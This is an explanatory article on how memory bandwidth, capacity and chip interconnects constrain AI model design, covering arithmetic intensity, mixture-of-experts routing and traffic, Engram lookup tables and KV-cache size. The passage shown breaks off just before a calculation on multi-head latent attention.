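# How memory and interconnect limits shape which AI architectures prevail

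## What limits an AI chip, arithmetic or moving data?

An AI model's architecture specifies which numbers the model stores, how it combines them and in what order. Almost all the large language models behind today's chatbots and coding assistants use some variation of the transformer architecture, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. These models run on specialised processors, mostly Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), with Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) the best-known alternative. One such chip can perform around a thousand trillion multiplications and additions every second. But the numbers must first reach its arithmetic circuits, and moving them there takes time and energy. In much of a language model's work, moving the numbers takes longer than the arithmetic. This favours architectures that move fewer bytes, sometimes by doing extra calculation. Their advantage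 has grown over the decades because arithmetic has sped up faster than memory or the links between chips.

### How a transformer works

A transformer handles text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. It converts each token into a vector, which in a large model is a list of several thousand numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer reads this running vector, called the residual stream, computes something from it and adds the result back. In earlier deep networks, each layer's output replaced its input, so a signal passed through a long product of matrices and tended to explode or fade before it reached the end. Adding the results instead allows far deeper networks, as Beren Millidge explains in *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026). After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by one more matrix to score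 every token in its vocabulary, and uses those scores to choose the next token.

A layer has two parts. The first, attention, passes information between tokens. From each token's vector the layer computes three shorter ones, a query, a key and a value. It then compares a token's query with its own key and those of the tokens before it, converts the comparisons into shares that add up to one, and averages the values in those proportions. In symbols, with the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, and with d as the length of a key:

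attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Softmax turns raw scores into shares. The second part, the feed-forward layer, processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a large matrix, applies a simple non-linear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The entries of all these matrices are the model's weights, or parameters. In a dense model, which uses every weight for every token, the feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of the weights, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026).

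During training, the model processes a long stretch of existing text and predicts the next token at every position simultaneously. A backward pass through the layers then computes how each weight should change to make the right tokens more likely. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed. Running the finished model is called inference and has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole input at once. In decode, it writes its answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the one before.

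Generating each new token requires the keys and values of all the earlier ones, which the model stores in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them at every step. Prefill, which processes the input, creates the cache. Each step of decode, which generates the output, reads the cache and appends one entry. With a long input, the cache can take up more memory than the model's weights. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026), Xiaoyu Ma and David Patterson of Google write that prefill resembles training and is usually limited by arithmetic, while decode is limited by memory.

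### Where the numbers sit

A GPU has a small amount of memory on the chip, beside the arithmetic circuits. This memory is extremely fast but holds only tens or hundreds of megabytes. The weights of a large model take up hundreds of gigabytes or more, so they go into separate memory chips. AI processors use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies next to the processor in the same package, each stack with one or two thousand data pins. Memory capacity is the number of bytes this memory can hold, and memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second the processor can read from it or write to it. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, has 80 gigabytes (GB) of HBM and moves 3.35 terabytes (TB) per second. Rubin, the 2026 generation, has 288 GB and moves 22 TB per second, according to the specifications collected in *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026), a paper on scientific computing.

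If a model does not fit on one chip, or if one chip would read its weights too slowly, engineers split it across many chips that exchange data over an interconnect. Fast scale-up links let any chip in a rack reach any other, with 72 chips per rack in Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Scale-out links run between racks or between sites. Reiner Pope, who worked on TPUs at Google and now runs the chip startup MatX, put scale-out at about eight times slower than scale-up in *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served*, a 2026 blackboard lecture for Dwarkesh Patel's podcast.

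### Operations per byte

Whether arithmetic or data movement sets the pace of a calculation depends on its arithmetic intensity, the number of arithmetic operations it performs for each byte it moves from memory. A chip has a matching figure, its peak operations per second divided by its bandwidth. A calculation whose intensity lies above the chip's figure keeps the arithmetic circuits fully busy, and engineers call it compute-bound. One whose intensity lies below leaves them idle for part of the time and is memory-bound. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines*, a chapter in a 2025 online textbook by Jacob Austin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, reduces the matter to two durations:

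time for arithmetic = operations ÷ operations per second

time for data = bytes ÷ bytes per second

A chip can usually calculate and fetch data at the same time, so a job takes about as long as the slower of the two, and at most the sum of their times.

To produce one token in decode, a chip running a dense model must read every weight. If the model has 70 billion one-byte weights and fits on a chip that reads 10 TB per second, reading the 70 GB takes 7 milliseconds. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, so the token takes 140 billion operations. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, the chip finishes them in 0.14 milliseconds. It therefore calculates for 2% of the time and spends the rest waiting for weights. The work has an intensity of 2 operations per byte, but the chip needs 100 to keep its arithmetic units fully busy.

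The remedy is to serve many requests with each read. If 50 people are waiting for their next token, the chip can load a slice of the weights and apply it to all 50 vectors before loading the next slice. Reading the weights still takes 7 milliseconds, but the arithmetic now takes 50 times as long, also 7 milliseconds, so the chip is fully used.

| Requests sharing each read | Reading the weights | Arithmetic | Time per step | Chip time per token |
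|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 ms | 0.14 ms | 7 ms | 7 ms |
| 10 | 7 ms | 1.4 ms | 7 ms | 0.7 ms |
| 50 | 7 ms | 7 ms | 7 ms | 0.14 ms |
| 200 | 7 ms | 28 ms | 28 ms | 0.14 ms |

Up to 50 requests, adding another costs almost nothing. Past 50, the cost per token stops falling and everybody waits longer. The 7 milliseconds is also the minimum time per token, so this chip cannot write more than about 140 tokens per second for one customer, however much they pay. Splitting the weights over ten chips would cut that minimum to 0.7 milliseconds, since each chip reads only its own slice. The arithmetic time would fall by the same factor, so it would still take 50 requests to use the chips fully.

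Commercial prices follow the same curve. Patel, the host, mentioned "fast modes" that deliver text 2.5 times faster for six times the price, and Pope explained them mainly by batch size, the number of requests that share a step. Pope estimated that the cost per token could be a thousand times higher with no sharing. A 2023 forum post, *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference*, reached a similar conclusion for 1.6 trillion one-byte weights spread over 20 H100s. For a single request, the arithmetic takes about 0.05 milliseconds and reading the weights from memory takes 27, so the chips calculate for roughly 0.2% of the time.

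Real chips need more sharing than the round numbers above suggest. For the usual 16-bit format, the DeepMind textbook puts the threshold at about 240 tokens on one of Google's TPUs and just under 300 on an H100. The tokens need not come from different people. A prompt of a thousand tokens supplies a thousand vectors at once, which is why prefill is compute-bound even for a single user and decode is not.

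Requests in a batch share the same weights, but each has its own KV cache, so batching doesn't reduce the cache reads per request. In the textbook's exercise on this, every item in the batch has its own matrix, so the bytes grow as fast as the operations and intensity stays at about 2 however large the batch. The figure of 50 in the example is therefore a minimum, because the chip must also read 50 separate caches. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (Yun, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes the traditional transformer as split in this way, with memory-bound attention and compute-bound feed-forward layers, and argues that newer designs have changed this split.

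A count of operations alone can be a misleading guide to how long a model takes to run. In *AI and Memory Wall*, Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024) ran three older transformers on an Intel server processor, including BERT-Base, which reads its whole input in one pass, and GPT-2, which writes token by token. These two have largely the same configuration and need similar numbers of operations, yet GPT-2 took far longer at every length because it moved orders of magnitude more data. The test used a general-purpose processor and handled one request at a time, which is the worst case for decode. Gholami and colleagues note that large batches or long prompts would narrow the difference.

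### Why large matrix products suffer least

There is a mathematical reason why prefill and training suit these chips so well. In the early 1980s Jia-Wei Hong and H. T. Kung studied how much data a program must move to multiply two n by n matrices when fast memory holds S numbers and everything else sits in slow memory. They modelled the computation as a game with a limited stock of pebbles for fast memory and an unlimited stock for slow memory. They showed that a program using the ordinary method, which computes n³ separate products, needs on the order of n³/√S transfers, no matter how it sequences the work.

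*A Tight I/O Lower Bound for Matrix Multiplication* (2017) outlines a later, shorter argument that explains the square root. Each of the n³ products takes one entry from the first matrix and one from the second, and contributes to one entry of the result. If a set of products uses a entries of the first matrix, b of the second and c of the result, the Loomis–Whitney inequality from geometry limits their number to √(abc). If the program is divided into stretches of S transfers between slow and fast memory, the processor has access during each stretch to at most 2S entries of any one matrix, the S that fast memory held at the start and the S transferred. It can therefore do at most (2S)^(3/2) products per stretch, so all n³ products need at least n³/(2S)^(3/2) stretches. With S transfers in each, the total is at least n³/(2√2 · √S).

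Later work tightened the constant. *Red-blue pebbling revisited* (2019) lists a bound by Smith and van de Geijn of about 2n³/√S transfers for large square matrices. Since the multiplication takes about 2n³ operations, a program that reaches the bound performs about √S operations for each number it moves. With an on-chip memory that holds 64 million numbers, that is about 8,000 operations per number, far more than any current GPU needs to stay busy. Chip designers can raise this ratio by enlarging the on-chip memory, but doubling the ratio takes four times as much memory.

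Decoding a single token multiplies a matrix by one vector, so each of the n² weights is used for one multiplication and one addition, then not again until the next token. The processor therefore does 2 operations per weight it loads, and a larger fast memory doesn't raise that figure unless it can hold the entire matrix. Batching 50 requests turns the vector into a thin matrix with 50 columns, which raises the figure to 100 operations per weight and makes decoding a little more like the large square product that the hardware handles best.

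### How fast the gap has grown

In 1995 William Wulf and Sally McKee coined the term "memory wall" for a problem they saw coming. Processors and memory were both getting exponentially faster, but processors were improving at a higher rate, so the gap between them would grow exponentially too. Gholami and colleagues checked this prediction against server hardware from the past 20 years, including AI chips. Every two years, peak arithmetic speed grew by a factor of about 3.0, memory bandwidth by 1.6 and interconnect bandwidth by 1.4. Over the two decades, arithmetic speed increased about 60,000 times, memory bandwidth about 100 times and interconnect bandwidth about 30 times.

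*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers Nvidia's datacenter GPUs from the mid-2000s through 2025. Performance in arithmetic on 16-bit numbers, the format that most AI work has used, doubled every 1.43 years, while memory capacity and bandwidth took 3.29 to 3.41 years to double. Over two years, arithmetic performance therefore grew by a factor of about 2.6 and memory by about 1.5. These rates are close to the older figures, although the chips and the method differ. The memory maker Micron gave similar figures at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, with compute growing about threefold every two years and HBM bandwidth less than twofold, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Micron warns HBM wafer penalty is widening with every generation* (2026).

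The ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth has grown more slowly in recent years than these long averages suggest. Pope told Patel that it had stayed "reasonably stable" from the A100 of 2020 through the H100 to the first Blackwell chips, and published specifications support this fairly well. On an H100, about 300 tokens must share each read of the weights. Rubin, the next generation, performs about 17.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers and reads 22 TB per second, or roughly 800 operations per byte. At one byte per weight and two operations per weight, about 400 tokens must share a read. Switching formats leaves this threshold roughly unchanged, because halving the size of a number roughly doubles the speed of the arithmetic. The threshold has therefore risen by about a third in four years, far more slowly than a factor of 1.7 every two years.

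The discrepancy probably arises because much of the growth in arithmetic came in jumps. Nvidia added hardware for 16-bit numbers in 2016 and matrix units called Tensor Cores in 2017, and a trend line through those years includes both. Micron also has a reason to stress that the problem is getting worse, since it sells the memory. But even if the ratio holds steady at 300 or 400, a model that performs 2 operations per byte is still limited by data movement. The gap that matters for architecture had opened by 2020 and has not closed since.

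### Edges and distances

Geometry is part of the reason that moving data can limit an AI chip. Arithmetic circuits fill the chip's area, while the connections to memory and to other chips run along its edge, which engineers call the shoreline. Doubling the side of a square chip makes room for four times as many arithmetic circuits but only doubles the length of the edge. Designers also can't keep enlarging the chip. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, GPU dies have approached the largest area that the optical equipment can print in one piece, and Nvidia has moved to joining several dies in one package. Meanwhile, each new manufacturing process has packed more circuits into the same area without lengthening the edge.

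Memory makers have responded by pushing more data through each stretch of the chip's edge. According to the specifications in Ma and Patterson, the bandwidth of an HBM stack rose from 128 GB per second in 2013 to 2,048 in 2026, a sixteenfold increase in 13 years. The gain came from faster pins and, in the latest generation, twice as many of them. Nvidia's chips went from four stacks to eight over roughly the same period.

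Links between chips limit performance in the same way as memory bandwidth, but more tightly. The DeepMind textbook gives the example of a multiplication split over two TPUs that can send each other 45 GB per second. To avoid waiting on the link, each chip has to perform about 4,400 operations for every byte it sends, against 240 for every byte it reads from its own memory. A larger batch does not help, because the chips exchange partial results, which grow with the batch. The matrix has to be wider instead, with more than about 8,800 numbers along the dimension that the chips divide. At the scale of a rack, cabling is the constraint. Twice as many GPUs need twice the density of wiring, and Pope describes racks already near their limits on space, weight, power and cooling. Decode also sends many small messages, and Ma and Patterson argue that the delay on each one then matters more than the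 bandwidth.

Moving data also takes energy, and the longer the wire, the more it takes. Off-chip memory is very far away on the scale of a transistor. Patel and Singh cite a standard estimate, for chips of an older generation, of 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules to fetch 64 bits from ordinary off-chip memory, against a few picojoules for an on-chip arithmetic operation. (A picojoule is a trillionth of a joule.) HBM uses much less energy because it sits so close to the chip. By the approximate power figures in Ma and Patterson, an HBM4 stack uses about 24 picojoules per byte, or some 200 for 64 bits, while a module of ordinary DDR5 server memory uses nearly ten times as much. Even so, reading the 70 GB in the worked example once from HBM4 would take about 1.7 joules. The 140 billion operations would take about 0.4 joules at three picojoules each, and a modern chip working on 8-bit numbers should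 need much less.

### Which resource costs most

Millidge's essay ranks memory bandwidth as the most expensive resource on Nvidia-style GPUs, followed by arithmetic and then memory capacity. It explains that a stored number can sit passively, whereas reading it or calculating with it takes energy every time. A weight that the chip must fetch for every token therefore takes much more energy than one the model rarely reads.

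The top of this ranking is well supported, and spending on chip components is consistent with it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that memory rose from 52% to 63% of the component cost of AI chips between early 2024 and late 2025, while the dies that do the arithmetic stayed near 13 or 14%. Epoch AI also uses the combined bandwidth of all AI chips shipped since 2022 as a rough proxy for the world's capacity to serve AI models. That total is about 70 million TB per second and has been growing by a factor of 4.1 per year. Since the bandwidth of a single chip grows much more slowly, most of the increase must come from making more chips.

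Memory capacity's place at the bottom of the ranking is less certain. Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, argue that every mainstream GPU has too much arithmetic and too little memory to hold a modern model, which would make capacity scarce. Pope sees a surplus, at least for weights, because a model with a trillion weights needs about a terabyte and a Blackwell rack holds well over ten. Both can be right, because Yuan and Long measure capacity per chip and Pope measures it per rack. Long inputs and many simultaneous users can still fill a rack with KV caches.

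HBM buyers also have to buy capacity and bandwidth together. Tom's Hardware reports that HBM costs about five times as much per bit as DDR5 and takes roughly three times the wafer area for the same capacity, because so much of each die goes to data paths and power delivery. Most of that premium pays for speed. Capacity is cheap in ordinary memory, and an extra weight in HBM adds little to the cost of a token if the model seldom reads it. But adding capacity is expensive for an engineer who has run out of HBM and has to buy another GPU to get more.

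With that qualification, a GPU design usually benefits from storing more or calculating more in order to read less data. A design that saves operations by fetching more bytes can run slowly despite its low operation count. These tradeoffs depend on the hardware. Groq and Cerebras chips rely on large on-chip memories, and Millidge ranks capacity as their scarcest resource and bandwidth as their most plentiful, so an architecture that suits a GPU may suit them badly.

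## Why do large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token?

The mixture of experts (MoE) is the most widely used design that stores more weights in order to read and calculate less for each token. An MoE layer replaces the one large feed-forward block of a dense layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. An MoE model can store trillions of weights while using a few percent of them for any one token. But it needs more memory capacity, and its chips have to send each other far more data.

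### How a token reaches its experts

Each MoE layer has a router, a small matrix with one row per expert. The layer multiplies the token's vector x by this matrix to get one score per expert, and softmax turns the scores into shares. The layer keeps the K highest-scoring experts out of N, runs x through each of them, and adds up the outputs in proportion to the shares. Many recent models also have one or two shared experts, which process every token. In roughly the notation that Elango, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) use in *LatentMoE*, with p for the shares and E for the experts:

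output = Σ pᵢ · Eᵢ(x) over the K chosen experts + Σ Eⱼ(x) over the shared experts

Each expert maps the vector from d numbers to m and back to d. The layer adds the sum of the chosen experts' outputs to the residual stream, and the next layer selects its own experts. DeepSeek-V3, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek at the end of 2024, selects 8 of 256 experts in each of 58 layers, so each token passes through 464 experts. Training determines which tokens each expert handles.

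Without intervention, expert selection tends to become unbalanced. An expert that receives more tokens early on learns faster, scores higher and receives still more, while others sit in memory almost unused. Early MoE models countered this by adding a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but the penalty competes with the goal of predicting text. DeepSeek's method adds a correction to each expert's score, and after every training step it lowers the correction for overloaded experts and raises it for idle ones. The corrections affect only which experts the layer picks, and the original scores still set the weight of each output. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on a model that also reads images, describes separate corrections for image and text tokens, since total use could be balanced even if image tokens were concentrated in a few experts. The model's developers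 still keep a very small penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single document.

### What the design saves

*Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) gives three proportions that sum up the economics:

stored weights ∝ N · d · m

arithmetic per token ∝ K · d · m

traffic between chips per token ∝ K · d

Adding experts raises N but not K, so the model grows without more arithmetic or traffic per token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compares the arithmetic needed to train DeepSeek's models with that needed for two well-known dense models. In the table, B stands for billion and a GFLOP is a billion operations.

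| Model | Stored weights | Active parameters | Training arithmetic per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 (MoE) | 236B | 21B | 155 GFLOP |
| DeepSeek-V3 (MoE) | 671B | 37B | 250 GFLOP |
| Qwen2.5-72B (dense) | 72B | 72B | 394 GFLOP |
| Llama 3.1 405B (dense) | 405B | 405B | 2,448 GFLOP |

Training takes roughly six operations per active weight, two on the forward pass and four on the backward pass, so the last column is roughly proportional to the third. Zhao and colleagues describe the saving as an order of magnitude, which is right in comparison with Llama. But Qwen needs only 1.6 times as much arithmetic as V3, which stores nine times as many weights.

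Using only a fraction of the weights also reduces memory reads for someone running the model alone. With one byte per weight, V3 reads 37 GB per token, while a dense model of the same size would read 671 GB. Zhao and colleagues report that V3 runs at nearly 20 tokens per second on a server that costs about $10,000, including a consumer GPU.

### Dense and sparse models with the same memory

The table makes capacity look free. If memory is the scarce resource, a fairer test gives both designs the same number of stored weights and the same training arithmetic. Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, ran more than 280 training runs on models with up to 5 billion weights and fitted a formula for the final training loss, the measure of how badly a model predicts text:

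loss = m(E) · N^μ(E) + n(E) · D^ν(E) + c

N is now the number of active weights, D the number of training tokens, and E the number of experts, with E = 1 for a dense model. Both exponents are negative, so increasing N or D lowers the loss towards a floor c. Training takes about 6 · N · D operations, so an MoE model that activates half as many weights can train on twice as much text with the same number of operations.

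Ludziejewski and colleagues tested the prediction on models with 1.1 billion weights in total. Versions with two and four experts reached a lower loss than the dense version and, once trained, needed 36% and 61% fewer operations per token. This corrects a 2022 conclusion by Clark and colleagues that routed models outperform dense ones only up to a certain size. Clark and colleagues had held the amount of training text fixed, so the MoE models could not use the computation they saved to train on more text, which is the main way they benefit from it.

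Dense models are still better in some cases. The next table gives the recommended number of experts, based on the formula, for three amounts of memory (a gaming GPU, an H100 and a server with eight H100s). The calculation includes a KV cache of 16,000 tokens.

| Training operations | 24 GB | 80 GB | 640 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 16 | 32 or more | 32 or more |
| 10²² | 4 | 16 | 32 or more |
| 10²³ | 1 (dense) | 8 | 32 or more |
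| 10²⁴ | 1 (dense) | 1 (dense) | 16 |

The formula explains the dense corner, where the budget is huge and memory is small. There, D is so large that the second term almost vanishes, leaving the first term, which grows when fewer weights are active. Large commercial models are in the opposite situation. *Kimi K2* (2025), the report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives 32 billion active weights and 15.5 trillion training tokens, which works out to about 3 × 10²⁴ training operations. Moonshot serves the model from machines with terabytes of memory.

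That is a large extrapolation from a formula fitted on small models that send each token to a single expert. Later work supports the direction, though. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) cites experiments beyond 50 billion weights in which MoE models matched or beat dense scaling with similar or less active arithmetic. Its analysis suggests that extra experts mostly change the constants in the scaling law, not the exponents, so MoE's advantage would last but not keep growing with scale.

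### Why the experts need a crowd

Each token uses few experts, but the next token may need any of them, so all of them have to stay in GPU memory, as Glenn Lockwood points out in notes on AI infrastructure. The experts also need a large batch, because the average V3 expert processes one token in 32. At the H100's threshold of about 300 tokens per read, V3 needs a batch of about 9,600 tokens, while a dense model needs 300.

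Elango and colleagues analyzed the same problem for Qwen3-235B, which picks 8 of 128 experts, on 64 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. They found that each expert needs 1,418 tokens per step to be compute-bound, while services built for quick replies typically supply a few hundred. Their threshold is probably too high, because they count one operation per weight instead of the usual two, a multiplication and an addition. Counting both lowers the threshold to about 430 tokens. These services would then fall just short of it instead of several times below it.

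Splitting one big matrix into many small ones also adds overhead. Lockwood cites Nvidia measurements in which matrix multiplication took 70% of the running time in dense models but only 50% in MoE models. The difference is overhead that grows with the number of matrices and hardly depends on their size.

### Traffic between the chips

Engineers usually put different experts on different chips, which is called expert parallelism. In every layer, each chip sends its tokens' vectors to the chips that hold the chosen experts, then collects the results. This pattern is called all-to-all because any chip may need to send data to any other. Dense models typically do not need all-to-all communication, according to *Scaling Intelligence* (Tithi, Abuhatzera and colleagues, 2025), a study of data-centre design from Intel and Georgia Tech.

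Zhao and colleagues calculated how fast DeepSeek-V3 could generate text if sending tokens to experts and back were the only limit. They assume that each GPU holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time. A token's vector has about 7,000 numbers and goes to nine experts, eight routed and one shared. Each number takes one byte on the way out and two on the way back. Each GPU's network card carries 50 GB per second between servers.

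3 bytes × 32 tokens × 9 experts × 7,000 numbers ≈ 6.05 MB

6.05 MB ÷ 50 GB/s ≈ 121 microseconds

DeepSeek splits each batch in two and overlaps the halves, so that one computes while the other's vectors are in transit. Even if the arithmetic adds no time, each layer still needs two rounds of communication, which take 242 microseconds in total. Over 61 layers that comes to 14.8 milliseconds per token, which limits each user to about 67 tokens per second. With a 900 GB/s link inside a Blackwell rack, each round would take 6.7 microseconds and the limit would be about 1,200 tokens per second, a figure Zhao and colleagues call purely theoretical.

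The cap of 67 is slightly too low, because only 58 of the 61 layers have experts and every chip can keep its own copy of the shared expert, which then needs no network. Correcting for both raises the cap to about 80. The choice of 32 tokens per chip matters more. With 16, the traffic would halve and the cap would double, but each read of an expert's weights would serve half as many tokens. An operator who wants both speed and a low price therefore needs faster links, and the step from 50 to 900 GB/s is the largest available. Tithi and colleagues found that adding chips to the group connected by fast links brings diminishing returns once all the MoE traffic fits inside it.

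Even over the fast links, communication can be the slowest step. For Qwen3-235B on Blackwell, Elango and colleagues estimate that all-to-all traffic takes about nine times as long as the experts' arithmetic when batches are large. With two operations per weight instead of one, it would still take four to five times as long.

### Sending fewer numbers

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s in servers of eight. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia built to satisfy US export rules. Lockwood estimates that if the experts were spread over 256 GPUs, a GPU handling one sequence of 4,096 tokens would send 32,640 vectors per layer, or 468 MB, and receive as much back. Over 58 layers, that makes 54 GB for the forward pass, which would take more than a second on a 50 GB/s link. The backward pass doubles the traffic.

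DeepSeek limited each token's experts to four servers. The token's vector then crosses the slow network between servers at most four times instead of up to eight, and the GPUs within each server pass copies over their fast links. The router sometimes has to skip a high-scoring expert because it sits in a fifth server, so the network's layout affects what the model computes.

LatentMoE shortens the vectors sent to the experts. The amount of weight data read per expert is proportional to d · m and traffic is proportional to K · d, so reducing d, K or m would lower at least one of them. Elango and colleagues reduce d because cutting K or m risks making the model worse. The total width of the experts a token uses, K · m, largely determines how rich a function the layer can compute. A LatentMoE layer multiplies each token's vector by a shared matrix that compresses it from d numbers to ℓ, sends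 the shorter vector to the experts, sums their outputs, and expands the sum back to d numbers with a second shared matrix. The router and the shared experts still receive the full vector.

Compressing the vector by a factor of four cuts both the traffic and the weight reads by the same factor. Designers can keep that saving or use it to have four times as many experts, with four times as many active. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes the second approach. Its standard layer uses vectors of 4,096 numbers and picks 6 of 128 experts, while its LatentMoE layer uses 1,024 numbers and picks 22 of 512. The traffic is about 8% lower, and the number of possible expert combinations rises from about 5 billion to about 10³⁸. Elango and colleagues offer that growth as a reason for better quality, but the extra combinations aren't necessarily useful. Their training runs are better evidence. In models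 of up to 95 billion weights, LatentMoE was consistently more accurate than standard MoE with the same computing resources.

Compressing the vector doesn't suit every model. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) describes an image-and-text model, with 32 billion weights and 4 billion active, that was tested with the vector compressed by a factor of two and twice as many experts. The final model kept the standard design because the extra matrices and routing work slow down training, and a moderately sparse model has less traffic to save. *Multi-Head LatentMoE and Head Parallel* (2026) describes a more radical change. It splits the vector into slices, gives each slice its own router and experts, and moves the data between chips before routing. Every chip then receives the same amount of data whichever experts the routers pick, and the volume no longer grows with K.

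### How far sparsity has gone

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token and activates 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights, according to its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026). LatentMoE limits the traffic this creates. According to the specifications on Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page, K3's vectors have 7,168 numbers, the same as V3's, but the layer compresses them to 3,584 before sending them to the experts. K3 therefore sends 57,344 numbers per token in each layer to its 16 experts, the same number V3 sends to its eight routed experts.

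DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from September 2026, goes slightly further, using 6 of 384 experts. The share of weights used per token has fallen less steadily, from 8.9% in DeepSeek-V2 to 5.5% in V3 and 3.2% in Kimi K2. It rose to 3.7% in K3, partly because K3's attention layers and shared experts run for every token. V4.1-Flash uses 2.9% when writing and half that when reading its input. K3.1 Pro, which succeeded K3 in November 2026, mainly changes some of the attention layers, as Raschka explains in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*.

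Training becomes harder at this level. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* describes how the compressed path applies nearly four matrix multiplications in a row, which at K3's size makes the numbers inside the model start to grow out of control. Moonshot rescales them before the expansion step and uses a gentler non-linear function. Load balancing also needed a new method, because DeepSeek's corrections move by a fixed step that has to be tuned and lags when the load shifts. K3 calculates its corrections directly from the distribution of router scores. Even a router that balances its experts on average can overload one chip in a given batch, and the other chips then wait for it. *Grouped Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) notes that K3's training software handles this by planning each batch as it arrives and making temporary copies of busy experts.

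K3 also needs a lot of hardware to run well. Five Rubin GPUs could hold its 1.4 TB of 4-bit weights, but in the launch announcement Kimi (2026) recommends 64 or more accelerators on fast links. The extra chips make large batches manageable and can't be there for capacity, since 64 Rubin GPUs could hold the weights a dozen times over. Each expert receives one token in 56, so a batch needs nearly 17,000 tokens to supply 300 per expert. Spread over 64 chips, that is about 260 tokens per chip.

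### Looking things up in a table

An expert still uses arithmetic to recall knowledge that never changes. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses the example "Diana, Princess of Wales". In the model it cites, the vector for "Wales" represents a country in the first few layers, then a royal title, and the person only at layer six. Cheng and colleagues, from DeepSeek and Peking University, built a module called Engram that fetches such knowledge from a table instead.

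For each token, Engram hashes the last two tokens and the last three into row numbers and reads the vectors stored at those rows. A hash is a fixed formula that maps any input to a number in a given range, so two phrases may get the same row. Engram therefore uses several hashes, each with its own table, because phrases that collide in one rarely collide in the rest. A gate then compares the fetched vector with the token's running vector and shrinks the fetched vector towards zero if it doesn't fit the context.

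Cheng and colleagues found that, with total weights and arithmetic fixed, loss was lowest when the tables took 20 to 25% of the inactive weights and the experts kept the rest. They then trained larger models, each with 3.8 billion active weights, on the same 262 billion tokens. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the dense model scored 48.6%, an MoE model with 26.7 billion weights scored 57.4%, and a model of the same size with some experts replaced by Engram tables scored 60.4%. Tripling the tables added only 0.2 points and lowered the scores on two coding tests, although they suspect that the bigger model needed longer training.

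The step from dense to MoE therefore gained about three times as much as the step from MoE to Engram. The stronger argument for Engram is that its weights can sit outside the GPU's memory. An MoE model selects a layer's experts only when the token reaches that layer, which is too late to fetch them from slow memory without a delay. Engram's row numbers depend only on the text, so the server can fetch the rows from ordinary memory while the GPU works on earlier layers. In Cheng and colleagues' test, a table of 100 billion weights kept outside the GPU slowed the model by less than 3%.

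DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses the idea in a released model, with 196 billion weights in tables and 552 billion in the rest of the model. It looks up sequences of two, three and four tokens at two points in the network, and each lookup returns 2,048 one-byte numbers, so the model reads about 12 KB of the 196 GB of tables per token. *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) proposes moving such tables into memory that several machines share. But when V4.1-Flash generates practice answers for reinforcement learning, DeepSeek keeps the tables in GPU memory, because other work uses so much of the servers' main memory that it could run out.

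## How do models keep a long input within memory?

Splitting a model into experts reduces the weights it reads for each token but does nothing for the KV cache, which grows with every token of input and output. In standard attention, each token adds this many bytes to the cache:

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

The formula appears in this general form in *HBF Sucks?* (2026), a study of flash memory for serving language models. The 2 stands for one key and one value. A layer runs attention many times in parallel, each time with its own short queries, keys and values, and each of these parallel runs is a head. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers each, and stores every number in 2 bytes:

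2 × 126 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 516,096 bytes

At that rate, a million-token input would need 516 GB for a single user, more than the 405 GB the weights take up at one byte each. Llama 3.1 accepts only 128,000 tokens, but several newer models accept a million.

### Holding the cache and reading it

The cache has to fit in memory while the model generates text, and the chip also has to read it again for every new token. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB of HBM, and Llama's weights leave 235 GB of that free. The cache for a 128,000-token input takes 66 GB, so the server has room for only three users with inputs that long. Each user supplies one token per read of the weights, and roughly 300 tokens should share each read to keep the arithmetic circuits busy, so with three users the circuits are mostly idle.

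Reading the cache slows every step. On the same server, one pass over the weights takes about 15 milliseconds, and reading the three caches adds another 7. *LOCKS* (Hwang, 2026) points out that cache reads come to take most of the time with long inputs and useful batch sizes.

Some remedies make each entry smaller, which cuts both costs. Sparse attention leaves the whole record in memory and cuts only the reading.

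### Smaller entries

Llama 3.1 405B shrinks its key-value cache with grouped-query attention (GQA), in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. The model has 128 query heads, and 16 share each set. If each head had its own set, the cache would be sixteen times larger, at more than 8 MB per token. However, the heads in a group retrieve less varied information, since they all search the same keys and draw on the same values.

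DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA) stores a compressed version instead. For each token, a layer produces one list of 512 numbers, from which it can work out the keys and values of all its heads when it needs them. It caches that list and 64 further numbers that carry the token's position. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers and uses 2 bytes per number:

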